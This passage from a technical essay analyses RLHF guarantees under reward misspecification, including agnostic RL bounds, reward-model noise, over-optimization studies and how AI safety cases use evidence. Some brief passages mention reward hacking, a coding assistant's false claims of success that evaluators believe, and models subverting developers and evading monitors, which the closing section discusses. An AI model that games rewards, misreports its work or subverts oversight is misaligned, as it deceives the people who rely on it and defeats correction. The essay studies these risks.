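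Large density ratios can make the correction noisy, so Xu and colleagues cap them in practice. Capping stabilizes the estimate but biases it, so it depends on the preference model again. DRPO also has the weaknesses of win rates. Suppose π_ref's responses have a reward of about 0.5. A policy that always earns 1 beats it 62 percent of the time, while one that earns 10 in 30 percent of cases and 0 otherwise beats it only 56 percent of the time, despite an average reward of 3. Without a penalty, maximizing the win rate over all policies under the Bradley–Terry model also maximizes the reward, but maximizing it over a restricted class may not.

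### How expensive best-in-class learning can be

In ordinary classification, competing with the best of a million candidate rules takes a number of examples proportional to log(1,000,000), which is about 14. Li (2025), in *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning*, studies whether anything similar is possible when a learner makes H decisions in a row, with A options each time. In general it is not. Some policy classes require on the order of

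min{ A^H, |Π|, SA }/ε²

samples to come within ε of the best policy in Π, where S is the number of states. This holds even if the learner can try any action in any state.

Trying one policy may reveal nothing about the others, as in the search for one hidden response in a misspecified bandit, whereas in classification we can test every rule on the same labeled example.

The important quantity is the spanning capacity of Π, which Li defines as the largest number of state-action pairs that its policies can reach at any one step, in any deterministic problem. A huge class can have a small capacity. Suppose there are two actions, and each policy takes the default action everywhere except in one state of its own. With 100 steps the capacity is only 101, however many states and policies there are, because a path has at most 100 states where a policy can leave the default.

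Li works out how the answer depends on the learner's access to the problem:

| Access | Finding the best policy in Π |
|---|---|
| Complete runs from the start | A small spanning capacity is not always enough, but it is with a further condition on Π |
| Restarts from any state | The number of samples grows with the spanning capacity, which is unavoidable in the worst case |
| Complete runs, plus starts from a given broad distribution of states | Can fail even with good coverage; works if Π is complete, a stronger condition than realizability |
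| Restarts and a broad distribution together | Works with good coverage if a small number of hidden states drives the problem |

Expert advice helps only under realizability. Suppose the learner can query the value of each action under an expert policy. If Π contains that policy, the amount of data the learner needs no longer depends on the spanning capacity. Otherwise, it can again grow at least in proportion to the capacity.

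### What carries over to language models

Developers of language models know exactly how each token changes the text and can restart generation from any prefix. They therefore have the strongest form of access in the table, and only the reward is unknown.

The basic lower bound still holds despite all of this. It requires only that one of many reachable outcomes carry a hidden reward, and we can know how tokens form a text without knowing which text people will like. A^H is extremely large for text, so the size of Π is the only practical limit in the bound. A policy class would be easy to search if each policy could differ from a default answer at only one position, with only one alternative token there, but fine-tuned networks are not restricted in this way.

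Li's lower bounds for learners with good coverage are less relevant. They use problems where the learner rarely sees the same state twice and can't tell which observations belong to the same hidden state. Text has no hidden transitions, so these constructions don't apply as they stand.

The positive result in the last row doesn't transfer either. Its coverage measure divides the probability of moving to a state by that state's probability under the broad distribution. Adding a given token to a prefix always produces the same next prefix, so the measure is at least the number of possible prefixes. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, that is 2.5 billion after two tokens.

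Language models have a reference policy, which the general theory lacks. Li describes a standard algorithm that chooses actions uniformly at random and reweights the results to estimate the value of every policy in Π, using on the order of A^H log|Π|/ε² runs. If the learner samples from π_ref instead, and no policy in Π gives a response more than C times as often as π_ref does, C replaces A^H. With C = 1,000, a million policies and ε = 0.05, the learner needs about 5.5 million samples. This is a best-in-class guarantee with K = 1, for rewards or for win rates against π_ref. But it is useful only for policies that stay close to the reference, and the divergences that Song and colleagues measured would require C above 10²¹.

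The KL penalty also lets a developer sample from π* without assuming that Π contains it. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the developer can draw a response from π_ref, keep it with probability exp((r*(x, y) − 1)/β), and otherwise draw again. The kept responses follow π* exactly. This takes at most e^(1/β) draws on average, which is 2.7 at β = 1 and about 22,000 at β = 0.1. With restarts, the developer can similarly estimate q* by averaging exp(r*/β) over completions of a prefix. Both procedures use extra computation instead of assuming policy realizability, but they need the true reward. With a learned reward r̂, they produce the policy that is optimal for r̂, so any error from a reward class that lacks r* remains.

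## Whether the assumption can be checked, and what a guarantee then promises

Most of the guarantees in the preceding sections either assume realizability or add a term for how far the class is from the truth. Misspecification would hardly matter in practice if large networks always made that term tiny. Nobody observes r*, so developers can't test directly whether they do, but they can check parts of the claim.

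### What a large network can represent, and what training reaches

A large enough network can approximate any continuous reward function, but developers choose the network before they know the reward, and they often train only part of the network. Shi and colleagues cite limited computing resources as one reason a policy class may be heavily restricted.

If the frozen lower layers of a reward model compute the same features for a correct proof and for a proof with a subtle error, the upper layers must give both proofs the same score. If the true rewards differ by 1, the model is wrong by at least 0.5 on one of them, however many weights the upper layers have.

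Low-rank updates restrict training by keeping a weight matrix fixed and adding a product AB to it, where A has only r columns and B only r rows. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns and r = 8, training adjusts 65,536 numbers instead of 16.8 million. Suppose there are ten kinds of prompt, whose hidden vectors before the output layer are linearly independent, and π* differs from π_ref only by making a different next token more likely for each kind. Matching π* by changing only the output layer takes an update of rank at least 9, so r = 8 is too small. Low-rank updates in many layers at once can do more, but the number of weights in the full network is still a poor guide to which policies such training can reach. Even when training can change every weight, gradient descent may stop at a worse function than the network could represent, which is one possible explanation for DPO's poor implicit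 rewards.

A more careful defence is that the reward model is wrong somewhere but accurate where accuracy matters. The realizable proof supports this, because its bound on the gap depends only on how much r̂ overrates the responses of π̂ and underrates those of π*. Large errors on responses that both policies almost never give do no harm, and neither does scoring a bad response too low. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the simplest case, a reward model that adds the same constant to every true reward. Every score is wrong, but best-of-N selection, which draws N responses from π_ref and keeps the one with the highest score, still picks the best of the N.

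But π̂ favors responses because r̂ scores them highly, so it tends to favor responses that r̂ overrates. Suppose 100 responses are equally good, and the reward model's errors on them are independent and normal with mean zero and standard deviation 0.1. On average, the top-scoring response is overrated by 0.25. Among 10,000 such responses, the top one is overrated by 0.39. Developers can check for this overrating after training by having people compare responses from π̂ with responses from π_ref and seeing whether they prefer those from π̂ as often as r̂ predicts. In this form, the defence is a claim about one trained policy that new comparisons can refute.

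### What held-out comparisons reveal

Researchers usually check a reward model by measuring its accuracy on held-out comparisons. This figure combines the effects of label noise, estimation error and approximation error. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) uses a large reward model as the true reward and draws noisy labels from it with the Bradley–Terry formula. Of the 300,000 labels, 33.6 percent disagree with the true ranking. The true reward would therefore score only 66.4 percent on these labels, so a reward model with 65 percent accuracy could be nearly perfect.

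Repeated labels help to separate out the noise. Let o be 1 if a person chose y₁ and 0 otherwise, and let P̂ be the model's predicted probability of that choice. On held-out comparisons,

E[ (o − P̂)² ] = E[ P*(1 − P*) ] + E[ (P̂ − P*)² ].

Two independently chosen annotators disagree about a pair with probability 2P*(1 − P*), so the noise term is half the rate of disagreement. If annotators disagree on 30 percent of pairs and the model's squared error is 0.17, then noise accounts for 0.15. The remaining 0.02 corresponds to a root-mean-square error of about 14 percentage points in the predicted probabilities.

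Accuracy is harder to split this way, because with the same 30 percent disagreement, the highest possible accuracy could be anywhere from 70 to 82 percent, depending on whether the disagreement is concentrated in evenly split pairs or spread over all of them. More labels per pair narrow this range. Some public preference datasets have several annotations per comparison, which *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) uses to estimate choice probabilities. When annotations are few, the noise estimate can be uncertain. In *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (2026), a study of emotion labels, one estimator attributes 39 percent of the best classifier's error to disagreement among annotators, while another attributes all of it. Complex or ambiguous prompts also cause more disagreement, as *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling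 from Noisy Preference* (2026) points out, so developers cannot measure the noise on easy prompts and subtract it everywhere.

Accuracy also doesn't measure the size of the rewards. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) reports that replacing half the training labels with random ones lowered a reward model's accuracy on the RewardBench benchmark only from 84.3 to 75.7 percent. Under the Bradley–Terry model, such labels shrink a fitted reward difference of 2 to 0.8, even with unlimited data. The ranking stays the same, but the policy at a given β changes a great deal. In the experiments of *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025), the most accurate reward model did not always improve the policy most, and different initial policies did best with different reward models.

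### Separating estimation error from approximation error

Once developers have subtracted the noise, they can train the same model on more and more comparisons and see where the remaining error levels off. The limit estimates the approximation error. But extrapolating to it requires a formula for the curve, and two reasonable formulas can disagree:

| Comparisons | Error if it follows 0.01 + 200/n | Error if it follows 3/√n |
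|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.0300 | 0.0300 |
| 20,000 | 0.0200 | 0.0212 |
| 40,000 | 0.0150 | 0.0150 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0102 | 0.0030 |

The class is misspecified under the first formula but not under the second. The two formulas differ by at most 0.0012 up to 40,000 comparisons, and detecting that difference would take on the order of 100,000 held-out comparisons. Neither rate is established for large networks in full training, so theory does not determine which formula to use.

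Developers can also repeat the exercise with a larger class. If the larger class's error levels off lower, the smaller class was misspecified or its training was worse. If both errors level off at the same value, the classes may still share a flaw. In the college-admissions example, two networks of different sizes will both fail if neither has the annotator's income as an input.

With enough labels on all three pairs from a set of three responses, developers can also test the Bradley–Terry model itself without fitting a reward model. Bradley–Terry implies that the log-odds of preferring the first response to the third equal the log-odds for the first over the second plus those for the second over the third. In the earlier example where people press the wrong button one time in ten, the rate of preferring the first response to the third differs by 2 percentage points from the rate this equation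 predicts from the other two pairs. For a single triple, developers need about 3,300 labels on each pair for this gap to reach two standard errors, though pooling many triples would require fewer labels on each. Passing the test shows only that some reward might explain the choices, not that F contains r*.

### Why nobody can observe the uniform error

Many of the theorems use an ε that bounds the reward error on every prompt and response. No sample can establish such a bound. Suppose developers could see the true reward of 10,000 responses sampled from the reference policy π_ref. If the reward model was accurate on all of them, the developers could conclude with 95 percent confidence that it is inaccurate on at most about 0.03 percent of that policy's responses.

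That is not enough. In the earlier example with overrated false answers, if π_ref gives such answers only 0.03 percent of the time, the learned policy at β = 0.05 still gives them 87 percent of the time. In general, if a share q of the reference policy's responses is overrated, with a learned reward Δ above that of ordinary responses, the learned policy gives mostly overrated responses once q exp(Δ/β) is well above 1. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) lists the question of when optimizing a learned reward remains safe as one of the field's most important open problems.

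Researchers can compute the gap exactly only when they choose r* themselves. *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks* (2025) does this in simulations with a wave-shaped reward and finds that noisier labels lead to larger gaps.

### Measurements of over-optimization

Over-optimization occurs when a policy's learned reward keeps rising while its true reward stalls or falls. In the classic study, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of people and trained proxy reward models on its preferences. As policies moved away from π_ref, gold reward first rose like the square root of the KL divergence and then declined. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), DPO and related methods deteriorate in a similar way at high divergences.

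Gao and colleagues varied the number of comparisons but found no clean law for its effect. Aouad and colleagues propose that the peak gain in gold reward, meaning the largest gain over all values of N in best-of-N selection, grows roughly like √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. They measured this peak for proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, using a gold model with 70 billion. They trained the proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and tested them on 128 new prompts with 8,192 responses each. The peak grew roughly as proposed. For the smallest proxy with noiseless labels, √(log M) accounted for 99.2 percent of the variation in the peak, compared with 80.3 percent for √M.

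A simple model explains the formula. Suppose every response has its own reward, drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation v, and a fraction p of all responses suit a given prompt. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, so on average at most 2pM of them suit the prompt. The best of that many normal draws exceeds the mean by at most about v√(2 log(2pM)). Limiting the divergence from π_ref to K also limits the gain to v√(2K), and the smaller limit applies. To double the limit from data, developers would have to raise 2pM to its fourth power, for example from 1,000 to a trillion.

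In this model the proxy is the average true reward given everything the comparisons reveal, so a policy's expected proxy reward equals its expected true reward. Loosening the divergence limit therefore never lowers the true reward of the best policy, and the model predicts a plateau rather than a decline. A decline requires errors that this ideal proxy doesn't have, which could come from a class that is too small or from a maximum-likelihood fit that overrates some responses. Not every flawed proxy produces a decline. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* cites a 2025 analysis by Khalaf and others in which true reward can also improve steadily, fall at once, or fall and then improve.

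The experiments give some support to the large-network defence. Peak gold reward kept growing up to 300,000 comparisons even for a proxy with less than 1 percent of the gold model's parameters, so more data was still helping at that scale. But the experiments do not test for an error floor, because all four formulas that Aouad and colleagues compare grow without limit. For the smallest proxy, log M fits about as well as √(log M). The experiments also used the gold reward to find the peak, which developers cannot do without r*. Best-of-8,192 corresponds to a divergence of at most about 8, while Song and colleagues measured 69 after DPO.

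### Reading one guarantee

Consider a reward model that is linear in d fixed features, with rewards between 0 and 1, and a second stage that can output any policy. Let ε now be the root-mean-square distance between r* and the pseudo-true reward r̃ on the data, after the best shift for each prompt. The fast rate for convex classes and the bound for shifted distributions combine to give

J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ 2√C · ( √(κd/n) + ε ),

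without constants and logarithms in the estimation term. C is again the largest density ratio to π_ref, for both π* and the learned policy, and κ is about 5 for this range of rewards.

| n | d | C | ε | Estimation term | Approximation term | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 100 | 10 | 0.01 | 0.14 | 0.06 | 0.20 |
| 100 million | 100 | 10 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| 1 million | 1,000 | 10 | 0.01 | 0.45 | 0.06 | 0.51 |
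| 1 million | 100 | 10 | 0.1 | 0.14 | 0.63 | 0.77 |
| 1 million | 100 | 1,000 | 0.01 | 1.41 | 0.63 | 2.05 |

With 100 features and ε = 0.01, the error from limited data dominates the bound until n reaches 5 million, and approximation error dominates after that. In the last row, poor coverage makes the bound useless, because keeping π_ref already guarantees a loss of at most 1.

The first row means that, with high probability over the draw of the comparisons, the learned policy's regularized value, averaged over prompts like those in training, is at most 0.20 below the best possible.

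This average can hide severe failures. Suppose a good answer has a reward of 0.8 and a severe failure a reward of 0, π_ref fails 10 percent of the time, and β = 0.1. Then π* fails about four times in 100,000. A learned policy that fails 25 percent of the time, more often than π_ref, has a gap of 0.199, so the guarantee allows it. Even a gap of 0.001 allows about three failures in 1,000 responses. Rewards also lie between 0 and 1, so a catastrophic answer can score at most 1 below a good one, however bad its consequences.

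The guarantee also concerns only expected reward over the training prompts, so a policy can satisfy it and still fail on unfamiliar ones. If one training prompt in 1,000 asks the model to operate a computer, failing on all of these lowers expected reward by at most 0.001, assuming rewards between 0 and 1. If no training prompt does, the theorem implies nothing about such tasks. Moreover, r* is only the reward that explains people's choices. If evaluators believe a coding assistant's false claims of success, a policy with a gap of zero is optimal according to their mistaken judgments.

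Sample sizes can be demanding even when ε is zero. In the theorem of Li and colleagues, a sample of n prompts determines the true weights exactly, with probability at least 1 − ρ, if

n > (128 L⁴/λ²) · ( log(1/ρ) + d log(432 R L⁵/λ²) ).

Here L is the largest length of a feature vector, R is the radius of the region of weights under consideration, and λ is a lower bound on how much the features vary in every direction. If the feature vector has d entries and length at most 1, λ cannot exceed 1/d. For d = 100, R = 3 and ρ = 0.01, the condition requires at least 2.1 billion prompts. This condition is sufficient but not necessary, so fewer prompts may be enough, though the theorem does not show that they are.

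### What safety cases rely on

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) presents them as one way for developers to explain why they think a system is safe enough to develop or deploy. A theorem about the suboptimality gap could in principle be part of such an argument, but the published frameworks rely on empirical tests and safeguards.

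In *Safety cases at AISI*, the British government's AI Security Institute argues that existing models lack the abilities needed for certain severe risks, such as an irreversible loss of human control, so capability evaluations are enough to argue that these risks are absent. More capable models may need other evidence. The company policies compared in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* also include capability evaluations during training and before and after deployment.

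OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, is closer to the subject of the theorems because it concerns reinforcement learning. OpenAI wants developers to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run, and describes full safety cases as "an aspirational north star". The guidelines, as summarized in the Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, include checking training data by hand and with AI agents, penalizing models that exploit their training environments, attacking the company's own containment systems to find gaps, and monitoring agents live. These measures address wrong rewards by finding and correcting cases, not by bounding an average error. OpenAI also made an alignment evaluation mandatory before wider internal use of its model Astra.

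By November, OpenAI had reported in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it had introduced safety cases and required stronger evidence of aligned behavior throughout training. It relies heavily on security and isolation during research because it "cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm".

*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, quotes announcements listing four claims that Apollo Research, an outside AI evaluation organization, will examine at OpenAI. One is that training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers' intentions. This claim concerns what the training reward favored. Apollo's evidence will include training data, checkpoints, evaluation results and records of interventions during training. The other claims are that strong tests do not elicit subversion, that models have not attempted it in internal use, and that monitors could detect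 the reasoning behind it.
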